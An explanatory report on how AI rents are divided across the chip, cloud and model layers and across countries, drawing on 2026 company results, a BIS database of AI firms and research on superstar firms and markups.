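# Where AI rents will accrue geographically, and what that means for global governance

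## What are AI rents, and where can they end up?

AI rents are the earnings that firms, workers, investors and landowners get from artificial intelligence beyond what they would need to stay in the business. They can take the form of company profits, very high salaries for a few researchers, gains on shares, or rising land prices near the offices and data centres the industry needs. Their location matters politically because a government can tax, spend and bargain with income within its reach, while a country that mainly pays for foreign AI has to find its gains elsewhere. It also matters for global governance (the laws, standards and international agreements that constrain how people build and use AI) because countries that earn the rents and countries that pay them have different reasons to accept common rules.

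Rents can arise at many points in the long supply chain behind AI products. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes this chain in *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026). It puts processors and fast memory chips at the base, followed by data centres and cloud services, training data and the tools for handling it, models, and finally the applications people use. The BIS reports that the largest firms in the chain come from the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

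### Rent, ordinary profit and the buyer's gain

*Taxation of Economic Rents* (Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey, 2020) uses the usual definition of rent from public economics, which is the part of a payment that exceeds the minimum needed to get the thing supplied. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year but would stay in her job for $150,000 collects $250,000 of rent, even if she did nothing underhand to get it.

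Profit in a company's accounts is usually larger than its rent. People who invest in a data centre want a return for waiting to spend their money (the normal return) and a further return for the chance of losing it (the risk premium). *Supernormal Returns*, a Tax Foundation paper by Watson and Muresianu that argues against higher taxes on investment, subtracts both of these and the temporary return on innovation from profit, and treats only the remainder as true rent.

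Subtracting the normal return is easy to describe but very hard to do. Watson and Muresianu list several American estimates that put the normal return at between 25 and 40 per cent of all corporate returns. They also list one of 74 per cent, which includes unincorporated businesses and loss-making firms and nets out interest and state taxes. *Distinguishing between normal and excess returns for tax policy*, an OECD paper, traces the difficulty to the lack of a clear definition of "normal". Some analysts use the yield on a ten-year government bond, while many others think the rate should include an allowance for risk.

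The required rate of return matters a great deal for an industry as risky as AI. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates the revenue Anthropic would need in ten years' time to justify the $965 billion valuation at which it raised money in May 2026. That revenue is $1.47 trillion if investors require 15 per cent a year, and $638 billion if they require 10 per cent, with nothing else changed.

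Whether the temporary return on innovation counts as rent also depends on when it is assessed. Before a laboratory spends a billion dollars training a model, it needs the prospect of selling the model far above its running cost, or it would not build it. Once the billion is spent, the laboratory would keep selling at any price that covered servers and electricity, so the same margin looks like pure rent. Schwerhoff and colleagues call such earnings investment rents and object only to the part that exceeds what was needed to motivate the investor. Investors sometimes earn less than that. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives the example of the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, reinvested the revenue to stay ahead of imitators, and needed a rescue by 1980.

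So far the AI laboratories look more like EMI than like a monopolist. Peterson reports that Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Garicano and Saa-Requejo (2026) note that the company had told investors to expect its first operating profit, about $559 million, in the second quarter of 2026, but reportedly expected losses again later that year. Rents at this layer are still mostly a forecast, but shareholders who bought early already hold them as capital gains, so they are located wherever those shareholders live.

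Buyers, whether households or firms, also gain consumer surplus, which is the value they get from a product beyond its price. It doesn't appear in company accounts, so researchers have to ask people about it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered about 1,900 American users of AI chatbots a hypothetical sum, picked at random between $1 and $500, to go without them for a month. The share who refused at each sum traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve gives an average value of $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year.

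Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this surplus with about $14.2 billion of consumer revenue worldwide in 2025, and conclude that users get most of the benefit. That is plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Participants did not actually have to give up their chatbots, and the median user's figure was only about $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. However, the estimate may also leave out some value, because 12 per cent refused even $500 and the calculation ignores anything above that sum. Revenue has also grown quickly. Peterson cites about $2 billion a month at OpenAI alone by March 2026, including revenue from business customers. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, an update from the same research group, raises the American surplus to $183 billion for July 2026. The rise since March came from an increase in users, as the average valuation fell slightly.

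Schwerhoff and colleagues observe that one could call the buyer's gain a rent too, since buyers also do better than the minimum they would accept. Distinguishing rent from buyers' surplus is useful for questions of geography, because a company can book its profit in a subsidiary on the other side of the world but cannot do the same with its customers' surplus.

### Why sellers of AI can earn rents

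A seller earns a lasting rent only if rivals cannot copy its product and buyers cannot do without it. In AI the clearest case is scarce chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers of the AI industry on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. American competition agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Use of the leading models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scores 4,174. The packaging that joins memory to processor scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000. A high score does not prove that a firm earns rents, because a firm can also win a market by being better at the work, but buyers of the last three products have few or no substitutes.

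Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that scarcity rents flow to the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the memory makers. They also observe that Nvidia and TSMC ration supply at contract prices far below what buyers would pay. If that is right, part of the rent goes to the cloud and AI companies that manage to get chips.

Training a model is a high fixed cost, the same whether one person uses the model or a billion do. A firm that charged only the cost of producing one more answer would never recover it, and only a few firms can spread it over enough customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. By the definition above, only the margin beyond what pays for training is rent.

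Patents and know-how matter because, unlike buildings, they have no natural location. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which physical capital and intellectual property are separate. Anyone can buy more robots and servers, so competition holds their owners to an ordinary return. The AI model and its intellectual property earn a rent, which leaves the country as a licence fee if the owner is foreign. Wossnig assumes this rent is about an eighth of national output, which he considers conservative.

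Some AI rents never appear as profit because they go to employees as pay, which company accounts record as a cost. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists specialised skills among the industry's scarce inputs, and laboratories bid up pay when they compete for the same few people.

Control of customers is stronger in some layers than in others. Garicano and Saa-Requejo stress that a business that reaches a model through a programming interface can switch supplier by changing a setting. The OECD sees more risk of lock-in in applications, where default settings, bundles with existing software and the nuisance of moving discourage people from switching. Firms outside the AI industry can control customers too. In Peterson's example, a model helps to discover a successful drug, but its developer might collect only usage fees while the pharmaceutical company, which has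 the factories and the distribution, keeps the profit.

Rents can also end up with landowners. The supply of land in a city centre is fixed, so when well-paid industries cluster there, the owners of nearby property gain without doing anything. Watson and Muresianu mention research on "superstar" cities where rents have outpaced construction costs because planning rules restrict building. Owners of sites with a good connection to the electricity grid may come to benefit in a similar way.

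### One payment of $100

In this invented example, a Brazilian firm pays an American AI company $100 for a year of service that is worth $160 to the firm. The AI company pays an American cloud operator for computing, and the cloud operator buys chips from an American designer. The designer pays a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) and memory makers in Taiwan and Korea.

| Who | Keeps | Of which costs | Of which profit |
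|---|---|---|---|
| AI company (United States) | $55 | $45 | $10 |
| Cloud operator (United States) | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| Chip designer (United States) | $15 | $3 | $12 |
| Foundry and memory makers (Taiwan, Korea) | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Total | $100 | $63 | $37 |

Profits come to $37, and the $60 of consumer surplus stays in Brazil. Together they total $97, the $160 of value minus $63 in production costs.

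The $37 is only a rough guide to the rents. Suppose the cloud operator uses $80 of buildings and servers for its part of the sale, and its investors want 10 per cent a year. Then $8 of its $10 is an ordinary return and $2 is rent. If a chip designer has $10 of equipment and its investors want the same return, $1 of its $12 is an ordinary return and $11 is rent. The $37 may also leave out several dollars of rent in the pay of the AI company's researchers, which is counted in the company's $45 of costs.

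*Capturing Value in Global Networks* (Kraemer, Linden and Dedrick, 2011) does this exercise for the iPhone 4, which was priced at $549. Apple kept about 58 per cent of the price as gross profit, Korean suppliers kept about 5 per cent, and workers in China, where the phone was assembled, received about $10 in wages. Each phone sold in the United States nevertheless added about $229 to the recorded American trade deficit with China. The paper assigns profits to the country where each company has its headquarters, which is a sensible shortcut. In the example above, this method would give the United States $32 and Taiwan and Korea $5.

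Headquarters, though, can differ from every place that matters to the people involved. With a few more invented details, the AI company's share of this one sale leads to five countries:

1. People use the AI in Brazil. Use and production can be far apart: the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), cites a Microsoft measure for late 2025 in which the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the heaviest users of generative AI and the United States came 24th.
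2. The work happens in Chile, where the data centre stands. Chile gets wages, electricity sales and perhaps property tax. (If "work" includes research and chipmaking, then California and Taiwan belong here as well.) It may not get much say. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, warns that a government with jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control it, because the operator also answers to its home country.
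3. The company books the profit in the Cayman Islands, where a subsidiary owns the rights to the model and charges for their use.
4. The owners live in Norway, whose savers hold the shares through a fund and receive the dividends and capital gains.
5. The company pays tax in the United States, which taxes the American parent on its subsidiary's income. Under other tax rules some of that money would go to Brazil.

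### When the price falls, or the savings move on

The price determines how the $97 is divided. At any price P between $63 and $160, the buyer gains 160 − P and the sellers together earn P − 63. Suppose a rival offers a similar service based on an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, and the price drops to $90. Brazil's surplus rises to $70. If the suppliers keep their terms, the AI company absorbs the whole $10 cut and earns nothing, while the cloud, chip and memory firms together still earn $27. At $70, the AI company loses $20 on the sale, and its investors in effect pay part of the Brazilian firm's bill. Anthropic's accounts for 2025 make this scenario plausible.

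This kind of competition is visible in the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models, which fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Cheaper models need not hurt chip companies. If the cut to $90 doubles sales and the chip designer can meet the demand, its profit rises from $12 to $24, and the price war among American laboratories makes Taiwan and Korea richer too. Competition among chip designers would cut their margins, but the saving would reach Brazil only if cloud operators and AI companies also had to compete on price.

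The $60 in Brazil is no more secure. If all the firm's rivals buy the same service, they will undercut one another until most of the saving has gone to their customers. If those customers are Brazilian households, the money stays in the country. If the firm handles telephone calls for a Portuguese bank, much of the gain goes to Portugal. A firm that reorganises its work better than its rivals can keep more, which is why Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect a large part of the value to go to companies that are good at using AI. If such a firm belongs to a Spanish group, its extra profit goes to Spanish shareholders.

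Suppose a Brazilian firm pays $100 abroad for an AI service that replaces $160 of Brazilian wages. The firm gains $60 and the workers lose $160, so Brazil as a whole comes out ahead only if those workers find other work that pays more than $100 in total.

The history of online platforms gives some reason to expect AI rents to concentrate in a few places. A handful of firms came to dominate search and social media. Akimitsu summarises research in which average American markups, the excess of price over the cost of one more unit, rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent, with the increase concentrated among the firms that already had the highest markups. Other economists attribute part of the fall in labour's share of income to such superstar firms, and the property market in a few metropolitan regions seems to fit the same pattern. These findings are disputed. Akimitsu also cites work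 in which national concentration rose while local concentration fell, and a study which found that the typical narrowly defined product market became less concentrated.

AI could follow the pattern of online platforms, with profits, salaries and land values concentrated in a few firms and cities. Alternatively, AI models could become interchangeable, with benefits spreading to users almost everywhere while a few chipmakers do very well. It is unclear which of these is happening, and how much of the money governments elsewhere could collect if it stays concentrated.

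## Which companies and countries earn the money from AI now?

In the third quarter of 2026, three suppliers of AI hardware, Nvidia, SK hynix and TSMC, made a combined operating profit of about $168 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI, the best-known independent developers of AI models, together lost more than $11 billion. Nvidia is American, SK hynix Korean and TSMC Taiwanese, so the profits from the AI boom are less concentrated in the United States than its best-known products are.

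| Company | Country | Layer | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | Chip design | $116bn | $78bn | 67% |
| SK hynix | South Korea | Memory | $79bn | $63bn | 80% |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Chip manufacture | $47bn | $27bn | 59% |
| Anthropic | United States | Models | $17bn | −$0.6bn | −3% |
| OpenAI | United States | Models | $10bn | −$10.9bn | −109% |

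Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments. OpenAI's figure is "adjusted", which usually means it leaves out costs such as pay in shares, so its full loss may be larger. Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October and the others' on 30 September.

### Profits along the supply chain

Nvidia designs the processors that train and run most AI models and pays other firms to make them. It reported that third-quarter revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and that it kept about 75 cents of each dollar after manufacturing costs. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. Nvidia assumes no sales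 of data-centre processors to China in its forecast for the next quarter.

TSMC makes chips in Taiwan for Nvidia, Apple and many others. The revenue and margin in the table come from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. Some of this profit comes from phone chips, but TSMC's sales by chip generation don't show how much, because the advanced processes that bring in 79 per cent of its wafer revenue make both phone and AI chips. The newest process also costs more to run at first, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a dip in TSMC's gross margin to rising shipments of 2-nanometre chips.

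TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML earns its money when chipmakers expand, so the Netherlands gains from new chip factories whether or not anyone profits from the AI that follows.

The most startling results are in memory. SK hynix makes high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. In the third quarter it made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, more than seven times its operating profit a year earlier (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung, the other Korean producer, and Micron in the United States sell in the same undersupplied market.

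SK hynix earns an 80 per cent margin even though it has two serious rivals. TSMC earns a lower margin, although it dominates advanced packaging, which scores about twice as high as high-bandwidth memory on Akimitsu's concentration index. Memory makers are charging as much as desperate buyers will pay, while TSMC charges less than its customers would pay.

Cloud companies buy most of this hardware and rent it out. The big ones (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle) are all American. Their accounts mix AI with ordinary hosting, software and advertising, so outsiders can't tell exactly what they earn from it. Their spending is easier to see. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet and about $170 billion for Microsoft. The same month, The Next Web's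 *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported that the construction boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash on running and expanding their businesses than they took in.

The two large independent model developers, further along the chain, are both in San Francisco. Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*) to $17 billion in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, citing the company's share prospectus). OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026).

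SK hynix and TSMC together earned about $90 billion, more than Nvidia. Counting the cloud companies would put American firms ahead again, and counting Samsung would raise South Korea's total. South Korea and Taiwan, two manufacturing economies with about 75 million people between them, are still among the largest winners, contrary to the common view that AI money flows to California and everyone else pays.

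### A count of AI firms in 32 economies

Quarterly results cover only the largest companies. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in the BIS working paper *The geography of AI firms*, built a broader database of companies that produce AI or its inputs. They started with every firm tagged as AI and machine learning, big data, or cloud computing in PitchBook, a commercial database of public and private companies. They then used GPT-5 Pro, an AI model, to separate producers of AI from users based on each firm's description. They checked the results by hand for each economy and added firms that the first filter had missed. They kept only firms worth more than $500 million, because data on smaller ones are poor.

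The result is 1,246 firms in 32 economies, of which nearly 700 are American and around 250 are Chinese. The table lists the ten largest groups and the layer that holds most of their value.

| Economy | AI firms | Where most of the value lies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | nearly 700 | Spread across layers |
| China | about 250 | Applications, with more spread than most |
| Euro area | 59 | Applications |
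| Israel | 42 | Applications |
| United Kingdom | 40 | Chips or applications (see below) |
| Japan | 26 | Chips and other computing hardware |
| India | 22 | Cloud and related services |
| Canada | 22 | Applications |
| Taiwan | 20 | Chips and other computing hardware |
| South Korea | 15 | Chips and other computing hardware |

The British entry is unclear because the paper's text puts the country in both groups. India's entry also needs care because Rishabh and Shreeti classified IT services companies such as Wipro as cloud infrastructure. No other category fitted better, but these companies mostly advise on cloud systems and connect them.

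Taiwan and Korea have fewer AI firms than Israel or Britain, but theirs are worth far more. At 2025 prices Taiwan's 20 firms were worth more than twice the island's annual GDP. The American firms were worth about as much as American GDP and the Korean ones about half of Korea's. AI firms made up 40 per cent of all stock-market value in the United States and 39 per cent in Korea, against less than 15 per cent in every other economy compared. (Taiwan is missing from that comparison because the researchers had no total for its stock market.)

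A single company's results can therefore affect a whole country's wealth. On 28 October, when SK hynix published its quarterly results, its shares closed up 10.9 per cent and Korea's main index gained more than 6 per cent, according to 董's Chinese account, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

AI firms took only about 13 per cent of listed companies' revenue in the United States and Korea in 2024, but made 23 and 26 per cent of the capital spending, respectively. So most of that 40 per cent reflects expected future profits. The figure also overstates the weight of AI because Rishabh and Shreeti classify whole companies, so a firm that sells phones or advertising as well as AI is counted at its full value.

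The $500 million cut-off excludes small firms that adapt foreign models for local banks, clinics or schools, which may make up most of the AI industry in poorer countries. More than half of the 76 economies in the paper's comparison have no firm above the cut-off. Including smaller firms would probably show AI firms in more countries but hardly change the totals, because a thousand firms worth $100 million each come to $100 billion, less than Nvidia's revenue for one quarter.

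The database also assigns each firm to one home country, though its owners may live anywhere. Nam reports that SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026; the part paid to foreign investors leaves Korea.

Economies with more venture capital for their size tend to have more AI firms, even after allowing for GDP and research spending. The link with bank credit is much weaker, as one would expect, since young software firms have little collateral. These are correlations across some 70 economies, and promising firms attract venture capital at least as much as venture capital produces firms. AI firms also tend to invest near home. About 64 per cent of American AI firms' investment deals and 74 per cent of Chinese ones are domestic. When AI firms from other countries invest abroad, much of the money goes to the United States, though Chinese firms are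 an exception. The capital gains of a Canadian or Swedish AI investor therefore depend partly on American start-ups.

### Did profit move to the model developers in 2026?

In May 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) that hardware firms took all the value of AI from 2023 to 2025, and that the laboratories began to take it once AI agents became useful for real office work in December 2025. Its main evidence is Anthropic's gross margin on running its models, which is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that answers customers. SemiAnalysis estimates that this margin rose from 38 per cent at the start of the year to above 70 per cent by the spring.

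In their account, newer processors and better software cut the cost of each token, the small chunk of text in which laboratories measure and sell output. Nvidia's best system in the spring produced about 17 times as many tokens per processor as the H100 of a few years earlier and cost only about 70 per cent more to own and run, which lowered the cost per token by roughly 90 per cent. Customers, meanwhile, paid according to the value of the work, so Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds and still widen its margin.

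The other part is that Nvidia and TSMC, at the top of the chain, have held back on prices. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a data centre with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system costs $38.10 per watt of capacity, against $37.40 for the previous generation, but does more than twice as much work per watt. Nvidia left most of that improvement to its customers. TSMC also chose not to raise its prices sharply when it could have, which the analysts call a mistake.

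For a few months the accounts seemed to support them. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, well above its own forecast, then lost $567 million in the third. Nolan gives the reasons from the prospectus. Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue. But price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue growth, and the company had to buy extra computing on short contracts at much higher prices. Its adjusted margin, which excludes donations and pay in shares, fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

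Anthropic signed the short contracts because it had more demand than computing power. It paid whoever had spare servers, so part of its gain from better chips went back to chip owners. As long as hardware is the bottleneck, a laboratory that grows faster than it planned will pass on some of its profit to them.

OpenAI fits the claim much worse. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it received. A company can earn a high margin on each answer and still make a large loss overall, because the margin excludes the cost of training the next model and paying the people who build it. Someone who believes in the shift would call that spending an investment, which a laboratory could cut whenever it wanted to collect its profits. But those profits would last only as long as customers stayed with an ageing model, which depends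 on how quickly rivals catch up.

SemiAnalysis's claim therefore describes revenue better than profit. Revenue moved quickly towards the laboratories, but profit in 2026 moved mostly from one kind of hardware to another. SK hynix's quarterly operating profit rose by roughly $54 billion in a year, at October's exchange rate, while Nvidia's rose by $41.5 billion from a much larger base. Nishball and colleagues had anticipated the gains in memory, reporting that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year and counting memory makers among the winners.

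Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent next quarter, a difference of more than $4 billion on revenue of $130 billion. More expensive memory is a likely cause, though new products such as Vera Rubin often start with thinner margins.

### Why profit is a poor measure of lasting rent

Some of the profit in these accounts comes from stakes in other AI companies. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a tenth of an AI lab, which spends the money on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company records $10 billion of revenue. A year later, new investors value the lab at $300 billion, so the stake is worth $30 billion and the cloud company books a $20 billion gain. All this could happen without any household or business paying for an AI product.

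Companies that sell computing power to AI developers often own shares in them too. Amazon and Google, for example, both supply Anthropic and own part of it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners.

Nvidia publishes a second profit figure that leaves out items such as gains on shares it holds, and comparing it with the official figure shows roughly how much those items matter. Nvidia reported earnings of $2.39 a share by the official measure and $1.87 by the other in the quarter to April 2026, so more than a fifth of its official profit came from outside the business of selling chips. In the quarter to October the two figures were almost the same, at $2.70 and $2.68. As a result, official net profit rose by only 9 per cent between the summer and autumn quarters, although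 operating profit rose by 22 per cent.

SK hynix is a more extreme case. Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand* gives its third-quarter net profit as 39.8 trillion won, 58 per cent less than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter net profit of about 95 trillion won, on revenue of about 79 trillion. Profit from selling memory can't exceed revenue, so a large gain from elsewhere, perhaps on investments, must have raised the second-quarter figure. A loss of some kind probably reduced the third-quarter figure, since tax explains only part of the gap between that quarter's operating profit of 83 trillion won and its net profit of 40 trillion. Anyone comparing Korea's AI earnings with Taiwan's by net profit alone would get opposite impressions from the two quarters.

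The same effect occurs in reverse at Anthropic. Its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and the company had to record that increase as a loss, while the lenders gained the same amount.

Capital spending distorts profits because buyers and sellers record it at different times. When a cloud company buys $60 billion of processors, Nvidia records the whole sale at once, but the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them, as depreciation. That is $3 billion a quarter over five years, or $5 billion a quarter over three. The combined profits of buyer and seller therefore look best when construction is fastest. If construction slows, Nvidia's sales drop immediately, while the buyers' depreciation continues for years.

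Nobody knows yet how long the processors will stay profitable. The seventeenfold improvement since the H100 suggests that old ones lose their value quickly. But Nishball and colleagues also found that the price of renting an H100 for a year had risen 40 per cent from its low in October 2025, so older chips still earned good money while new ones were scarce. If the shortage ends, cloud companies may find that they have spread the cost of their chips over too many years and so overstated their 2026 profits.

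Shortages raise memory makers' profits directly by pushing up prices. The industry has a history of boom and bust because high prices lead producers to build factories that later flood the market. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, suggests that long contracts are replacing that pattern for now. SK hynix has agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its production in 2027 and 2028. According to 董, the contracts typically run for five years, keep prices within an agreed range and require deposits. Managers told analysts that they expected the shortage to last until 2030 and that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the deposits are stronger evidence of demand because they make it harder for customers to back out.

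People who don't use AI pay part of these profits, because makers of phones and AI servers compete for some of the same memory. Nishball and colleagues put memory for phones at $6 to $7 a gigabyte in early 2026 and expected about $13 by the end of the year. If they are right, a phone maker will pay about $80 more by then for 12 gigabytes of memory, and phone buyers in countries such as Kenya and Peru may well pay some of that increase to Korean memory makers.

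Much of what chipmakers now earn comes from shareholders and lenders who are hoping for later AI sales. In the third quarter, customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $27 billion and paid Nvidia $115.8 billion. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, since cloud companies also use Nvidia's processors for their own products and for thousands of other clients. Anthropic has promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Nvidia has raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. If AI revenue disappoints, the hardware profits of 2026 will have been a transfer from investors, many of them American, to chipmakers and their shareholders.

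Share prices reflect investors' expectations about which of these profits will last, and those expectations changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. An index of American-listed chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). Nvidia fell 14 per cent on 20 November alone, after news that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, was examining possible accounting issues at the company. By then it had lost about $2.7 trillion in value since its October peak, according to Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) describes the inquiry as in its early stages, and many such inquiries end without action.

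Nvidia's earnings per share imply about 24 billion shares, so the company was still worth about $3 trillion after the fall. That is less than 12 times its latest quarterly profit, annualized, compared with about 22 times at the peak. Investors would normally pay much more if they expected that profit to continue, let alone grow, so many of them seem to think a large part of it is temporary.

Anthropic's shares, by contrast, began trading on the Nasdaq that same week and closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). First-day jumps are common, because banks tend to price new shares cautiously. But investors were marking down a company with $65 billion of quarterly profit while bidding up one that had just reported a loss, as one would expect if they thought SemiAnalysis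 was right about the direction but too early on the date.

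## Will a few firms keep the profits?

Investors who bid up Anthropic's shares in November were betting that a handful of AI developers will eventually earn lasting profits on the scale of Google's or Apple's. Economists call companies like Google and Apple superstar firms, meaning highly productive firms that take a large and growing share of their industry's sales and profits. Most research on them uses data from before the AI boom, but it still helps explain how a few firms can earn most of an industry's profit and what it would take for AI companies to do the same.

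### How superstar firms reduce the share paid to workers

Workers in most rich countries receive a smaller part of national income than they did a few decades ago. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, start with the labour share of a single firm, which is the part of its value added (sales minus materials and other bought-in inputs) that goes to employees:

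labour share = α ÷ markup

Here α measures how important labour is in production, and the markup is the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If α is 0.6, a firm with a markup of 1 pays 60 per cent of its value added to its workers, and a firm with a markup of 1.5 pays 40 per cent. The rest of the theory goes as follows:

1. Some firms are more productive than their rivals, so they can charge less and sell more.
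2. They pass on only part of their cost advantage to customers, which leaves them with higher markups and lower labour shares.
3. Something makes it easier for customers to find the best seller, such as foreign trade or price-comparison websites.
4. Sales move to the most productive firms, and the labour share of the whole industry falls even if no firm changes what it pays.

Suppose one firm pays its workers 40 per cent of its value added and all its rivals pay theirs 70 per cent. If the firm produces a fifth of the industry's value added, labour gets 64 per cent of the total. If its share grows to half, labour gets 55 per cent.

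Tougher competition causes this, but it also lowers each firm's markup, which raises the labour share inside the firm. Which effect is larger depends on how far the best firms are ahead of the rest. If productivity follows a Pareto distribution, the usual assumption in such models, the two effects cancel exactly. Labour's overall share falls only if there are more exceptionally productive firms than a Pareto distribution implies.

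Autor and colleagues tested the theory with the US Economic Census, which surveys business establishments every five years. They covered 676 industries from 1982 to 2012, in sectors that make up about 80 per cent of American employment and GDP. In manufacturing, where the data are best, the labour share (pay and benefits as a share of value added) fell by 18.5 percentage points. The average surviving manufacturer's labour share fell by only 0.2 points. But business moved to firms that already had low labour shares, which lowered the total by 18.7 points. Closures lowered it by another 5.5 points, and new firms raised it by 5.9.

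The result is less dramatic outside manufacturing. The census has no value-added figures for other sectors, so the researchers measured payroll as a share of sales. In retail, the movement of sales between surviving firms lowered that share by 5.4 points, but the share at the average surviving retailer rose by 4.4 points, and the overall fall was less than one point. The result also depends on the method used to split up the change. With an older method, more of the fall comes from inside firms, mainly the largest ones.

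Autor and colleagues also found that patents and productivity grew faster in the industries where sales concentrated fastest. That suggests superstar firms won customers mostly by being better. The trends in Europe are similar even though its competition authorities have been stricter, which is evidence against the explanation that American authorities became too lenient.

The shift from pay to profit matters for geography because employees mostly spend their money near where they work, while profits go to shareholders wherever they live. A country can therefore keep all its shops and still lose a good part of the income from them.

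### Are profit margins really rising?

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that average American markups have risen from 21 to 61 per cent. The median firm's markup didn't change, and part of the rise came from high-markup firms gaining market share.

Economists can't observe marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) directly, so they infer the markup from what a firm spends on inputs it can easily adjust, such as materials:

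markup = output elasticity ÷ share of sales spent on the input

The output elasticity of an input is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1 per cent more of it. If a firm spends 50 cents of each dollar of sales on the input and the elasticity is 0.8, its markup is 1.6. If the elasticity is 0.7, the markup is 1.4. The firm's accounts show the spending, but the elasticity has to be estimated, and much of the disagreement is about how to do that.

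A high markup also doesn't guarantee a high profit, because the margin has to cover research, software, head offices and other costs that don't vary with sales. A markup of 21 per cent leaves about 17 cents of each dollar of sales above marginal cost, and one of 61 per cent leaves about 38 cents. In the same data, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger found that the average profit rate rose from 1 to 8 per cent. So, very roughly, a third of the extra margin became profit and the rest paid for overheads.

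Another objection, from Equitable Growth's *Markups, macroeconomics, and the changing U.S. economy*, is that the data cover only companies listed on the stock market. Autor and colleagues partly answer it with census data on all manufacturers. Under one of their four methods, the average markup rose from about 1.2 in 1982 to 1.8 in 2012, while the median was flat or falling in some versions. But the census doesn't record some fixed inputs, such as software and know-how.

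Some of the increase may also reflect power over workers. A firm that pays its staff less than they are worth to it spends a smaller share of its sales on labour, so the formula gives a higher markup even if its customers pay a fair price. The dispute continues, and the National Bureau of Economic Research lists a critical comment on De Loecker and Eeckhout's 2017 working paper, along with their reply and the critics' rejoinder. In a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout defend the finding. They attribute the rise largely to market share moving between firms and to a fall in the share of revenue that firms spend on variable inputs, and report that output elasticities have not risen.

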